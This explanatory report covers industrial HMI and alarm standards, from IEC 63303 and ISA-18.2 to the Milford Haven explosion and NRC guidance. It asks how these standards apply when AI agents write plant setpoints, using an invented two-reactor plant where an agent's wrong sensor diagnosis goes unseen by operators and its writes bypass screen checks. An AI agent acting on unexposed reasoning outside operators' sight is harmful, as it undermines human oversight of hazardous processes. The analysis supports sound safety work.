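# Human-machine interface standards for industrial control and their limits when AI agents run the plant

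## Operators, control systems and AI agents in an industrial plant

A human-machine interface (HMI) is the hardware and software that people use to monitor and operate a control system and the physical process it controls. In a refinery, chemical plant or power station, it is usually a bank of screens in a control room. Operators monitor and adjust the process from those screens and may go a whole shift without touching a valve by hand. Industry standards specify how the screens, alarms and controls should work, and they assume that engineers have defined the automation's behavior in advance. Control rooms are now beginning to use AI agents, which reason about the plant while it runs.

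An invented plant, with made-up numbers, makes the parts easier to follow. Its two reactors, A and B, run reactions that give off heat, and they share a supply of 200 cubic meters per hour (m³/h) of cooling water. Each reactor gets 100 m³/h, and the operator may set either flow between 60 and 140 m³/h.

### From the sensor to the valve to the screen

A flow meter in the pipe that carries water to reactor B sends its reading to a controller, often a programmable logic controller (PLC). *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek et al., 2025) describes a PLC as an industrial computer that reads sensors, performs calculations and drives motors or valves. Large plants link many controllers into a distributed control system.

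The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value it tries to hold. Most loops of this kind use proportional-integral control. If *e* is the setpoint minus the reading, the controller calculates

valve opening = starting value + *K* × (*e* + (1/*T*) × the sum of *e* over time)

where *K* and *T* are constants that an engineer chose when tuning the loop. Suppose a pump weakens and the flow drops to 96. The error is now 4, so the valve opens a little at once, and it goes on opening for as long as any error remains. That second effect is what brings the flow back to 100 instead of leaving it slightly short.

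The same reading goes to the operator's screen, next to the setpoint, the valve opening and the mode. A mode is a named state that determines who or what controls a piece of equipment. In manual, the operator sets the valve opening and the controller does not change it. In automatic, the operator chooses the setpoint and the controller moves the valve. Many systems add a cascade mode, in which another controller supplies the setpoint. In a real reactor, a temperature controller would commonly supply the setpoint for the cooling flow. The invented plant has no such controller, so when B's temperature changes, the flow stays the same until somebody changes the setpoint.

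*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes the layers of control in a continuous chemical plant. Control loops hold flows, pressures, temperatures and levels near their setpoints, and more advanced programs coordinate the loops. When a severe disturbance or a failed instrument breaks the assumptions behind that automation, the plant relies on alarms, manual action by operators, and automatic shutdown.

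An alarm tells the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that needs a timely response. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks an action or forces a shutdown when a stated condition holds. For example, it can block feed to the reactor while the cooling pump is off. The safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings the plant to a safe state whatever the ordinary controllers are doing. Engineers place alarm limits inside shutdown limits so that a person has some time to act. In the invented plant, B's alarm comes at 90 °C and its automatic shutdown at 95 °C. Relying on the shutdown is undesirable because it stops production and, as Alhazmi points out, the sudden change carries its own risks.

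### What "deterministic" means here

Engineers call this kind of control deterministic, which here means fixed-logic control, where someone specified the response to each input and internal state before the system ran. The flow error and the running total in the controller's memory determine a single valve opening, which anyone with the configuration can calculate on paper.

The process itself comes with no such guarantee, because pipes foul, the feed changes in composition and instruments drift. If B's flow meter starts to read low, the controller will open the valve further and overcool the reactor while the screen shows a steady 100, even though the logic is running exactly as designed. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*. They write that conventional methods give "certified,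 deterministic responses to the faults anticipated at design time", but that no ready-made recovery exists for any other fault. The international vocabulary standard that Xia (2026) cites in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* similarly defines "automatic" equipment as working without human intervention "under specified conditions". Outside those conditions, the operator has to take over.

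A system can also be repeatable without being deterministic in this sense. An engineer could configure a language model to return the same text whenever it received the same input, but nobody would have specified or seen that text before the plant ran.

### How an agent reaches a decision

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to read plant data, reason about it, and call tools that may change the plant. In most recent research the model is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to generate text. In the process Xia describes, software combines a standing instruction with a description of the plant's current state, the model processes the combined text, and other software converts the model's answer into a command.

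A tool here is an ordinary function that the model can call. Hofmann and colleagues gave their models three tools, which read a machine value, overwrite it, or adjust it by an amount or a percentage. When a user asks for 80 °C, the model selects the overwriting function and fills in the variable and the number. The function contacts the PLC and returns the result, and the model can then call the reading function to check the change. The team tested this on a test PLC and then on an industrial spray-coating machine. The functions do the arithmetic deterministically, but the model still supplies the inputs. When told to reduce a motor's speed by 10, OpenAI's GPT-5 left out the minus sign, so the function raised the speed by 10.

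In that experiment a person decided what should change, whereas an agent that supervises a plant works this out from the data. It reads measurements and alarms, interprets them, plans a response, calls a tool and checks the result. Vyas and colleagues put a validator between the plan and the tool, a program that tests each proposal against the plant's rules or in a simulation. The validator returns each rejected proposal to the model with the reason. After a set number of failed attempts, a fallback that engineers prepared in advance takes over.

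Forming a view of the plant is the step in an AI agent's work that has no counterpart in a control loop. The agent may draw on trends, piping diagrams, procedures and maintenance notes, and it composes its conclusion for the particular situation. If reactor B appears warmer than expected, its temperature sensor may be reading high, scale may have built up on the cooling surfaces, the feed may be stronger than the last laboratory sample showed, or a technician may have swapped two cables yesterday. Two of these may be true at once, and many other causes are possible. This reasoning is open-ended, in that the system's designers did not list the possible conclusions in advance.

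A designer can fix the list of possible faults in advance. Alhazmi makes the model choose its diagnosis from twelve named faults, which at least makes the answers countable, but a fault nobody thought of has no name of its own. Vyas and colleagues advise against using an LLM agent where a set of rules already captures the problem, because the agent would then only be looking up answers. The plants with the most to gain from an agent are those where no complete list exists.

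An agent's actions are much easier to specify than the beliefs behind them. Engineers can define which setpoints an agent may write, between which values and how often, but they cannot list every belief about the plant that might lead the agent to use that permission.

### A wrong diagnosis inside the permitted range

In the invented plant, an agent now writes the two cooling-water setpoints. Reactor B's sensor correctly reads 84 °C, but the agent decides that the sensor reads 4 °C high. It concludes that B is at 80 °C and has cooling to spare, so it moves 30 m³/h of cooling water from B to A, leaving A with 130 m³/h and B with 70 m³/h.

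Both values lie between 60 and 140, and the total is still 200. The flow controllers carry out the change as they would for an operator. The agent reads the flows back and finds 130 and 70. Its check succeeds because it tests whether the command arrived and doesn't test the diagnosis.

Reactor B then warms by 0.5 °C a minute.

| Minutes after the change | B's true temperature | B's temperature as the agent calculates it | Event |
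|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 °C | 80 °C | Agent moves the water |
| 12 | 90 °C | 86 °C | Alarm |
| 22 | 95 °C | 91 °C | Automatic shutdown |

The steady rate is a simplification, since reactions that give off heat usually speed up as they warm. For the first few minutes, the temperature rise does little to reveal the mistake, because a reactor that really was at 80 °C would also warm up after losing 30% of its cooling water.

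Commercial software already makes similar judgments about sensors. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes an agent that flags frozen or drifting readings when the deviation is too small to set off an ordinary alarm. The system can also automatically replace a drifted reading with a calculated one. In the invented plant, the alarm still uses the raw reading. If it used the agent's corrected figure, it would sound only when B had reached 94 °C, 20 minutes after the change and two minutes before the shutdown.

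### Four ways to connect an agent to a plant

How much such a mistake affects the plant depends on what the owner allows the agent to do. In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only gives advice. It reports that B's sensor seems to read high and suggests moving some water, and the operator either types in new setpoints or ignores it. Products of this sort are in commercial use. Honeywell (2026) launched its Experion Operations Assistant in March, after Chevron and TotalEnergies had piloted it. In September the software company ControlRooms launched four agents that detect and troubleshoot plant problems for staff, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. AI advice can also come from models other than language models. Evonik reported in November that its Oxeno business uses a fast model of the process,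 built from more than a million simulated operating scenarios, at sites in Marl and Antwerp. The model recommends efficient operating points on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision.

An agent can also propose a change that takes effect once a person approves it. This is close to advice, except that the two new setpoints are ready to apply and the operator only has to judge the change, not devise it. Honeywell's Forge Cognition, a commercial product near this boundary, is for buildings rather than process plants. It has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but the company has not switched on the autonomous one, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*. Honeywell's chief technology officer expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two or three years, after which customers will decide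 when to switch to autonomous mode.

The agent in the two-reactor example goes further and writes setpoints itself, within limits. Whether anyone uses this commercially depends on what counts as an agent. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error against a measure of success, already run equipment directly. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, reported that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted one at a chemical plant. Yokogawa has since built the technique into CENTUM, its distributed control system. Its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November. Operators follow the AI block from their usual station as they would an ordinary control loop, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), though that is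 a machine-written news summary.

Such a controller falls between the two categories. It is not strictly fixed logic, because nobody specified its response to each input. But it produces a control output, such as a valve position, rather than a theory about why reactor B is warm.

Language-model agents that write setpoints are still being tested. *Narrow and Deep* (October 2026) describes one on a real air-handling plant of the kind that keeps industrial dry rooms dry, and is unusual in using commercial equipment. Alhazmi used a simulated chemical plant. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, used a simulated distillation column where the model could write new setpoints every five minutes.

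Honeywell's Experion Cognition is harder to classify as an agent or as fixed logic. Honeywell (2026) presented it in June as a platform that makes automated decisions, demonstrated live at the petrochemical company Borouge's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi, and planned to sell it from the third quarter. A Honeywell manager quoted by Control Global stressed that "we're not generating this on the fly at runtime" and that the customer's experts verify every situation before operators can use it. If so, much of the reasoning happens at design time, and the product is closer to fixed logic than the word "autonomous" suggests.

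Finally, several agents can coordinate units that share resources. In the invented plant, an agent for A might ask for 30 m³/h and an agent for B might give it up, based on the same false belief about B's sensor. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal, which strips out carbon dioxide and sulfur compounds, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reported that engineers had trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, keeping the plant's existing safety functions, and that a detailed evaluation was still under way. Language-model agents that negotiate over shared equipment remain at the research stage. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran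 and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated them on a power-distribution case in which one agent sought low cost, another sought resilience, and both needed the same diesel generators and batteries. The agents could negotiate directly, go through a mediator, or rely on a fixed procedure.

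## What the interface and alarm standards require

An operator who works alongside an agent still monitors the plant through screens and alarms. Interface standards cover how a company designs, uses and maintains its screens, while alarm standards cover which signals may interrupt the operator and how often.

The international interface standard is *Human machine interfaces for process automation systems* (IEC 63303, 2024). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) derived it from an American standard, *Human Machine Interfaces for Process Automation Systems* (ISA-101, 2015), from the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for control engineers. Both standards are meant to help users detect, diagnose and properly respond to abnormal situations. The IEC defines these as disturbances in which the control system cannot keep the process within its normal operating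 range.

ISA's committee originally planned to cover more than it did. *ISA101 HMI Standard Nears Completion*, by co-chairs Lehmann and Wilkins, includes color conventions, screen navigation, pop-ups and help screens in the standard's scope. The first real draft, in June 2010, drew 699 comments, and the total had reached 3,786 by the time the committee voted. According to Wilkins, in *ISA-101.01, Human Machine Interfaces for Process Automation Systems*, the committee eventually kept the "what" in the standard and moved the "how" into separate technical reports.

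ISA-101 does not prescribe colors, shapes or software tools, so two plants can both follow it and have screens that look nothing alike. Bonnie Ramey, a control engineer at the chemical company DuPont, described the standard in Control Global's *Advice on implementing ANSI/ISA standards for operator interfaces* (2017) as a guide to a responsible design process.

### Requirements, recommendations and examples

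In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use, so a company has to meet the requirements only if it wants to claim conformity, unless a regulator or contract makes the text binding. The US process-safety rule for highly hazardous chemicals, for example, requires employers to document that their equipment follows recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices, and companies often cite published standards to show what those practices are.

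The European standards body CENELEC adopted IEC 63303 without changes. Its national members must publish the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones by September 2027, but this requirement does not apply to plants. VDE's *Human machine interfaces for process automation systems* (2025) is the German edition.

Much of IEC 63303 is optional, even for a company that claims conformity. The main clauses mix requirements with recommendations. IEC labels the life cycle, the table of access rights, the list of display types and the navigation speeds as examples. The sample displays are in an "informative" annex, which contains no requirements. IEC also does not require a particular HMI platform or technology. ISA's 2022 technical report on HMI philosophy, the most practical guide to the first step, has no mandatory content, according to a note in the extract on GlobalSpec.

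The requirements of IEC 63303 include, by reference, some or all of the content of IEC 62381, on acceptance tests, and IEC 62443, on cybersecurity.

Neither interface standard has a newer edition yet. ISA still lists the 2015 text, along with technical reports from 2019 and 2022. IEC gives 2026 as the "stability date" of IEC 63303, when its committee is to reconfirm, withdraw or revise it.

### The life of an interface

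The IEC life cycle has four stages: specify, design, implement and operate. Lehmann and Wilkins recall that work on the American draft stalled until the committee borrowed the life-cycle idea from the standards on functional safety and alarm management.

In the specify stage, the owner writes an HMI philosophy and a style guide and assembles a toolkit. The philosophy sets out principles and responsibilities for every vendor's equipment on the site. Nimmo writes in *Best Practices in High-Performance HMI Design* that the style guide interprets the philosophy "in the language of a given vendor". The toolkit is a library of ready-made symbols and program modules. In the invented plant with two reactors, the philosophy might reserve red for urgent alarms. The style guide would give the exact shade and line width for that plant's control system, and the toolkit would include a reactor symbol that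 already has the right border.

Design covers the console, the HMI system and the individual displays, and it depends on task analysis, which IEC defines as finding out what users require by reviewing the tasks they perform. For example, to move cooling water from reactor A to reactor B, the operator needs both temperatures and their recent trends, both flows, the 200 m³/h total, the permitted range and the mode of each controller.

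Older displays often failed that test because designers copied them from piping and instrumentation diagrams, the engineering drawings that show where every pipe and sensor is. If A and B were on separate drawings, the operator had to switch between two screens. Yokogawa's *ISA-101*, an article published shortly before the American standard, recommends basing displays on tasks instead.

In the implement stage, the company builds and tests the displays and consoles, trains the users, commissions the system and verifies the result. The operate stage runs from the first day in service through maintenance to decommissioning.

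Management of change, audits and validation continue throughout. Management of change is a company's procedure for reviewing and recording alterations. If a technician moves a pressure sensor, somebody has to update the display too, and Yokogawa observed that most sites had no systematic way of doing so. IEC includes some requirements for the procedure but leaves the procedure itself to the owner. Audits check whether people are following the agreed practices. Validation checks whether the installed interface meets its requirements, which include the philosophy, the style guide and the results of the task analysis.

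Validation is limited by the quality of those documents. If the task analysis left out the transfer of cooling water, an interface with no suitable display for that task could still pass validation.

IEC allows for equipment that comes with its own screens, such as a compressor with a supplier's control panel. Where full uniformity is impractical, the owner should formally assess how the supplier's interface deviates from the site's philosophy and decide whether the differences need mitigation.

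### Who may do what

IEC 63303 has a clause on user types that ISA-101 lacked, and its training clause covers operations, maintenance, engineering, administrators and management. In the invented plant, an operator could change B's cooling setpoint within its permitted range, but changing the range itself or the controller's constants would require an engineer's access rights. A maintenance technician might see the sensor's diagnostics but have no control over the flow, and a manager might have view-only access. IEC's table of credentials is an example, so each owner decides what access to give each type of user.

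The IEC defines an operator as a "person who monitors and makes changes to the process", which does not obviously include an AI agent. The definition also affects training, because the company has to prepare that person for disturbances as well as normal running.

Ramey considers operator training the most important stage once a site has agreed on its own standards. She trained more than 50 operators on new displays and reported that 99% understood and accepted the change once they had practiced on working examples from their own areas. After training some operators from a simple batch process, she took them to one of the site's most complex control panels, which they had never seen but which used the same design philosophy as their own control room. When asked to find the panel's highest-priority alarm, every operator found it and named the right corrective action.

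This result is encouraging, although it comes from the engineer who taught the operators. They had also just finished their training, so the exercise cannot separate the effect of good displays from that of recent instruction. It tested only whether they could find and follow guidance for a known alarm, which is much easier than diagnosing an undocumented fault.

### Four levels of display

The interface standards arrange displays in up to four levels, from a broad view with little detail to a narrow, detailed one. Yokogawa describes four as the recommended maximum, and Ramey notes that some plants need fewer.

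| Level | Main purpose | In the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of everything one operator is responsible for | Production rates, total cooling demand, active alarms |
| 2 | One unit or major task, with the most common controls | Both reactors with temperatures, flows, trends and setpoints |
| 3 | Detailed work such as startup and shutdown | Reactor B with its feed, pumps and interlocks |
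| 4 | Troubleshooting or a single piece of equipment | Diagnostics for B's temperature sensor |

A Level 1 display often has no controls, because it lacks the detail an operator needs before changing something. At DuPont, every measurement or device that can raise an alarm, trigger an interlock or control equipment must appear on a Level 3 display. An operator who suspected that B's sensor was reading 4 °C high would notice the odd temperature at Level 2 and investigate the instrument at Level 4.

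IEC's sample displays also include one for control logic and one for a procedure. If the logic is fixed, the logic display can show exactly which condition is keeping a pump from starting, because the condition was part of the logic before the plant ran and the designer only has to draw it.

The hierarchy is meant to give operators situation awareness, which IEC defines as perceiving and understanding "the current state of the actual process conditions" and being able to predict future states. For reactor B, that means seeing 84 °C, understanding that the reactor is warmer than it should be, and expecting it to reach 90 °C in 12 minutes if it keeps warming by 0.5 °C a minute.

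More detail can help when the control scheme is hard to follow. One DuPont process distributes a flow among several tanks, and the old screens showed only a row of tank levels. Engineers added lines, which operators could turn on and off, to show which controller was acting on which valve. Ramey reported that overflows fell by more than half. This is again one site's own figure with no comparison group, but the suggested explanation, that operators could now see which tank was most likely to overflow next, is plausible.

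### Entries, errors and delays

IEC 63303 also has clauses on data entry, navigation and avoiding errors. Typical safeguards include an entry field that rejects 1,000 m³/h when the operator meant 100, or a request for confirmation before a pump stops. The standard also gives examples of how many decimal places to show. This detail matters in practice. Greg McMillan, who conducted the Control Global interview, has seen people become so obsessed with making numbers match exactly that they tune controllers badly to remove differences that do not matter.

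Four performance measures concern time. Call-up time is how long a new display takes to refresh all its elements after someone requests it. The others are how often the display updates, how long a new value takes to reach the controller, and how long the operator waits to see the change on the screen.

Slow confirmation can cause errors. Suppose the operator presses a button that raises B's cooling flow by 10 m³/h, but the screen still shows 100 for several seconds. The operator may assume that the first press failed and press again, which raises the flow to 120. The tolerable delay depends on the equipment. The display for a tank that takes a day to fill can be slower than the display for a compressor.

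### The Milford Haven explosion

An accident in Wales strongly influenced the alarm standards. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven. Operators spent about five hours trying to bring the plant back to normal before it exploded. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its investigation in 1997 as *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven, 24 July 1994*.

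HSE found that pumps had kept feeding liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid flowed through the pressure-relief system toward the flare, which was not designed for so much liquid, and an outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously, and rebuilding cost around £48 million.

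In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. They could not have spent even ten seconds on each without falling behind. Alarm priorities did not help much, because 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms were classed as high priority.

The displays made things worse because they gave no adequate overview of the process. The operators could not easily compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out, which might have exposed the false valve reading. HSE also criticized the training for long upsets, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had properly assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. A quieter alarm system would have given the operators more time to think, but their screen would still have shown the wrong valve position.

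HSE later commissioned research on alarm systems. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published a widely used alarm guide, EEMUA 191. ISA published its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. IEC published an international counterpart, IEC 62682, in 2014, and the current edition is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). IEC (2022) describes its technical changes as minor and based on the 2016 revision of ISA-18.2. One of them adds packaged systems, equipment that a supplier delivers with its own controls, to the scope.

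### When a signal counts as an alarm

Under the IEC definition, a signal is an alarm only if it indicates a problem that needs a timely response from the operator. Many signals don't meet this definition. A message that reactor A has finished a batch doesn't indicate a problem. A reminder that a pump is due for service next month may matter to the maintenance department, but it doesn't require the operator to do anything now. If an interlock has already stopped the feed and the operator has nothing left to do, the event can go into a log without sounding an alarm.

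Companies apply the test through rationalization, in which a team reviews each proposed alarm and records why it should exist. The record typically includes the likely cause, the consequence if nobody acts, the operator's action and the time available. For reactor B's high-temperature alarm, it might look like this:

- Likely causes: too little cooling water, stronger feed, or scale on the cooling surfaces.
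- Consequence: automatic shutdown at 95 °C and lost production.
- Operator's action: check the flow to B, restore the cooling water and reduce the feed if necessary.
- Time available: 10 minutes from the alarm at 90 °C, if B warms by 0.5 °C a minute.

The operator has less than the full 10 minutes, because the reactor takes time to respond. If extra cooling needs four minutes to stop the temperature rise, the operator has six minutes left. IEC divides the operator's part into detecting, diagnosing and responding, and all three must fit into those six minutes.

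If B could warm at 1 °C a minute, its temperature would reach 95 °C five minutes after the alarm, which would leave the operator one minute. Moving the alarm to 87 °C would raise that to four minutes, but a reactor that often runs at 86 °C would then set it off after small, harmless changes. A team may decide that no alarm setting gives enough time and that the plant needs an interlock.

The record also gives the team a basis for setting priorities. A common method combines the severity of the consequence with the time available to respond, so an alarm that leaves one minute to prevent an injury ranks above one that leaves an hour to prevent a poor batch. ISA-18.2 suggests that about 80% of the alarms that sound should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Milford Haven's 87% is a share of the alarms configured in the system, so it is not strictly comparable, but a system with that mix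 could hardly have come close to the suggested split.

The design of each alarm affects how often it sounds. If B's temperature reading fluctuates by a few tenths of a degree around 90 °C, an alarm that starts and clears at exactly 90 °C will sound repeatedly. Engineers can add a deadband, so the alarm clears only when the temperature has fallen to 89 °C. They can also add a short delay, so a momentary spike does not set it off.

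Some ways of hiding an alarm are legitimate. An operator can shelve an alarm temporarily, for example while a technician fixes a faulty sensor. Designed suppression uses logic to hide an alarm that has no meaning in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is supposed to be off. For longer repairs, staff can take an alarm out of service. IEC 62682 provides for displays of all of these alarms, because forgetting that an alarm is hidden can be as dangerous as not having it.

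### Limits on the number of alarms

ISA-18.2 gives numerical targets for the alarm load at each operator's console.

| Measure | Target in ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|
| Average rate | About one alarm per 10 minutes is very likely to be acceptable; about two is the most an operator can manage |
| Peak rate | No more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Time in an alarm flood | Less than about 1% |
| Share of all alarms that comes from the 10 most frequent | About 1% to 5% |
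| Stale alarms, which stay active for more than a day | Fewer than five on any day |
| Chattering alarms, which repeatedly start and clear | None |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. A common rule is that a flood begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes. The two operators at Milford Haven received alarms at a rate of 250 in 10 minutes. Even if they had shared them evenly, each would have had 125, more than 12 times the threshold.

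These figures are rules of thumb. The right number depends on the process, the operators' skill, the quality of the displays and what the operator must do in response to each alarm. Ten alarms caused by one failed pump are much easier to handle than ten caused by unrelated faults. An average of one alarm per 10 minutes over a month looks acceptable, but it could hide long quiet periods and a few overwhelming floods, so the peak rate and the time in flood matter more after an upset.

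A low alarm rate doesn't mean the alarms are useful, either. In the two-reactor example, the agent transferred cooling water by mistake, and this set off only one alarm before reactor B shut down, which counts as excellent by the table's standards.

IEC 62682 requires monitoring of the alarm system but only recommends the performance metrics it gives. It also separates requirements from recommendations in several other areas.

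| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Highly managed alarms, and new or modified alarm systems | Other new or modified alarms |
| Training records | New or modified highly managed alarms | Other new or modified alarms |
| Performance | Monitoring the alarm system | The metrics for judging it |
| Audits | Carrying them out | Details of the audit process |

Highly managed alarms are alarms that the owner controls more strictly, for example because they help prevent injuries. A plant could conform to the standard with alarm rates well above the suggested limits, as long as it measured those rates and met the other requirements. An auditor would still have good reason to ask what the company was doing about the high rates.

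Ramey described three processes at DuPont whose consoles were side by side in one room. At the first, an alarm sounded every minute or two, and the operator kept one hand on the keyboard to silence it. The color for the most urgent alarms also marked devices that were off or closed. The second console had gray graphics and only a handful of active alarms. When a new one arrived, the operator went to the relevant display and read the guidance before acknowledging it. The third was halfway through changing from the first style to the second. Half of its displays still used alarm red for any pump that was off, so the operator couldn't tell from the color alone whether a red pump had a problem.

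### The control room around the screens

IEC refers readers to the ISO 11064 series, from the International Organization for Standardization, for the wider design of control rooms. Its seven parts cover general principles, room layout, workstations, displays and controls, lighting and noise, and evaluation. These details affect what operators notice, so a well-designed display is less useful if glare hides part of the screen or if two operators who need to coordinate cannot see each other.

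In the analysis phase of ISO 11064, before any screen design, the design team lists the functions that the control center has to perform and allocates each to people, machines or both. It then defines the operators' tasks. For the invented plant, the team would decide whether people, a machine or both divide the cooling water between the reactors. If a machine does it, the operator supervises the machine's choice of the two flows instead of choosing them, and the displays have to support that supervision.

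### Nuclear guidance on automation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes far more detailed guidance for free. Much of it goes back to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve there had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The NRC published the first version of its interface guidelines, NUREG-0700, in 1981.

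Its companion, NUREG-0711, sets out how the agency's staff review an applicant's whole human-factors program. Revision 3, from 2012, has 12 elements. They start with program management and lessons from earlier plants, continue through the allocation of functions, task analysis and staffing, and finish with monitoring how people perform once the plant is running.

Validation is stricter under the NRC than under the process-industry standards. The NRC expects operating crews to work through realistic scenarios, including failures, on a simulator while evaluators compare their performance with criteria chosen beforehand. Under the IEC's definition, a company can validate an interface through testing or other objective evidence that it meets the written requirements. A simulator test can reveal a problem that the requirements missed, such as two displays that work well separately but confuse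 an operator when a fault requires both.

NUREG-0700 contains the guidelines for the interface itself. They are not mandatory, and an applicant can propose another way to meet the NRC's regulations. Revision 3, from 2020, goes further on automation than IEC 63303, which has no separate clause on the subject. Under the NUREG-0700 section on automation, operators should be able to see the automation's goal and mode, what it is doing and how well it is working. The section also covers mode changes, the division of work between people and automation, and failures that require an operator to take over.

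The NRC also has guidelines for computerized operator support systems, which help people diagnose faults or choose a response. Under these guidelines, a program should explain to the user how it reached its advice. The NRC wrote them with older kinds of software in mind, but the two-reactor plant shows why such explanations are needed. A display that showed only the new flows, 130 and 70 m³/h, would look normal. If it also gave "B's sensor reads 4 °C high" as the reason for the change, an operator who knew that a technician had calibrated the sensor that morning would have grounds to reverse the change.

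## Where the standards give no guidance on agents

In the two-reactor example, an agent wrongly decided that reactor B's temperature sensor read 4 °C high, so it moved 30 m³/h of cooling water from B to A. Suppose the plant's screens fully follow the interface standard, IEC 63303. Three minutes after the move, an operator opens the Level 2 display and sees the following.

| | Reactor A | Reactor B |
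|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 81 °C, falling slowly | 85.5 °C, rising |
| Cooling-water setpoint | 130 m³/h | 70 m³/h |
| Measured flow | 130 m³/h | 70 m³/h |
| Permitted range | 60–140 m³/h | 60–140 m³/h |
| Mode | Automatic | Automatic |
| Alarms | None | None |

Everything on the display is correct, and B is 4.5 °C below its alarm threshold. The agent had permission to write these values, the operator has completed the required training, and technicians tested the display before it went into service.

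The display doesn't show the operator the agent's estimate that B is at 81.5 °C. It also omits the agent's evidence, which might be an old maintenance note and a rough heat calculation, and its next step, which might be to take another 10 m³/h from B. The operator can't even tell whether the agent or a colleague entered the two numbers.

It is debatable whether such a display complies. IEC's definition of situation awareness includes the ability to predict future states. B's temperature in 20 minutes depends on how much water the agent leaves it, so the operator cannot predict the reactor's state without some idea of what the agent will do. Processing Magazine's *Bridging the gap between automation and operator awareness in the process industries* divides situation awareness into detection, diagnosis and response, and warns that operators with poor awareness end up relying on alarms to know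 when something needs doing. This operator is in that position until the alarm at minute 12. A strict auditor could fail the display on these grounds, while a lenient one could argue that the definition concerns "the actual process conditions", all of which are on the screen.

IEC 63303 does not prohibit agents, and IEC applies it to any controlled process with an HMI, whatever the technology. Its provisions on situation awareness and change management can cover agents in general terms. But its scope, clause headings and alphabetical list of definitions do not mention AI, agents or autonomy. This absence alone is weak evidence of a gap, because a provision can deal with a problem under another name.

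### Operator, control system or script

IEC defines an operator as a person who monitors and changes the process. An AI agent does both, so only the word "person" excludes it. IEC defines a control system as one that responds to signals from the equipment or an operator and generates signals that make the equipment operate as desired. That definition covers the agent, but it also covers every loop controller in the plant. The agent also resembles what IEC calls a script, which is software that performs tasks on the HMI system, usually after an operator's action or some other trigger.

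The choice affects what counts as an abnormal situation, defined as one the control system cannot contain. Suppose scale builds up in reactor B over several weeks and the agent compensates with more and more cooling water. If the agent is part of the control system, the buildup doesn't count as abnormal until B needs more than 140 m³/h, when no spare cooling is left. An ordinary temperature controller can hide scale in the same way, but operators know it responds only to temperature, so they can watch the flow for signs of trouble. With an agent, a higher flow to B could also mean that the agent predicts stronger feed or has determined that A needs less cooling.

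If the agent is a user instead, the owner has to decide what access rights to give it. The groups in IEC's training clause are all defined by jobs that people do. The definition of an HMI is slightly broader, because it refers to use by "the operator and others".

Treating the agent as a user also creates a practical problem. People enter setpoints through the screen, which can reject 1,000 m³/h or ask for confirmation. An agent usually calls a function that writes directly to the controller, so it bypasses those checks unless engineers repeat them in the function or the controller. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 left out a minus sign and a motor sped up by 10, which shows why the location of the check matters.

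The standard can be defended on responsibility. IEC defines an industrial automation and control system as all the personnel, hardware, software, procedures and policies that can affect safe, secure and reliable operation. The agent clearly falls within that definition, and the asset owner is responsible for it. IEC 63303 also incorporates the IEC 62443 security series by reference, and one part of that series has requirements for identifying and authenticating software processes as well as human users. An owner can therefore give the agent its own account, so the log shows whether the agent or a person moved the water.

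The standards cover responsibility and security in general terms. Their definitions do not specify whether an agent's decisions should meet the expectations for a trained operator or for a controller, so an owner could reasonably write either into the site's HMI philosophy.

### Mode labels and mode confusion

Reactor B's controller is in automatic, which in this plant used to mean that the operator had chosen the setpoint, but now the agent chooses it. An obvious remedy is to add a mode called "agent". IEC's definitions don't rule this out, because they don't define "mode". IEC's definition of a faceplate, the small panel for operating a control loop, also covers a device, a sequence or some "other entity", so the agent could have its own faceplate.

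A new label would help prevent a familiar kind of mistake. Suppose the operator sees B warming, types 100 into its setpoint and turns to another job. The agent still controls the setpoint, and five minutes later it writes 70 again. The operator's action would have been correct if the controller had been in plain automatic.

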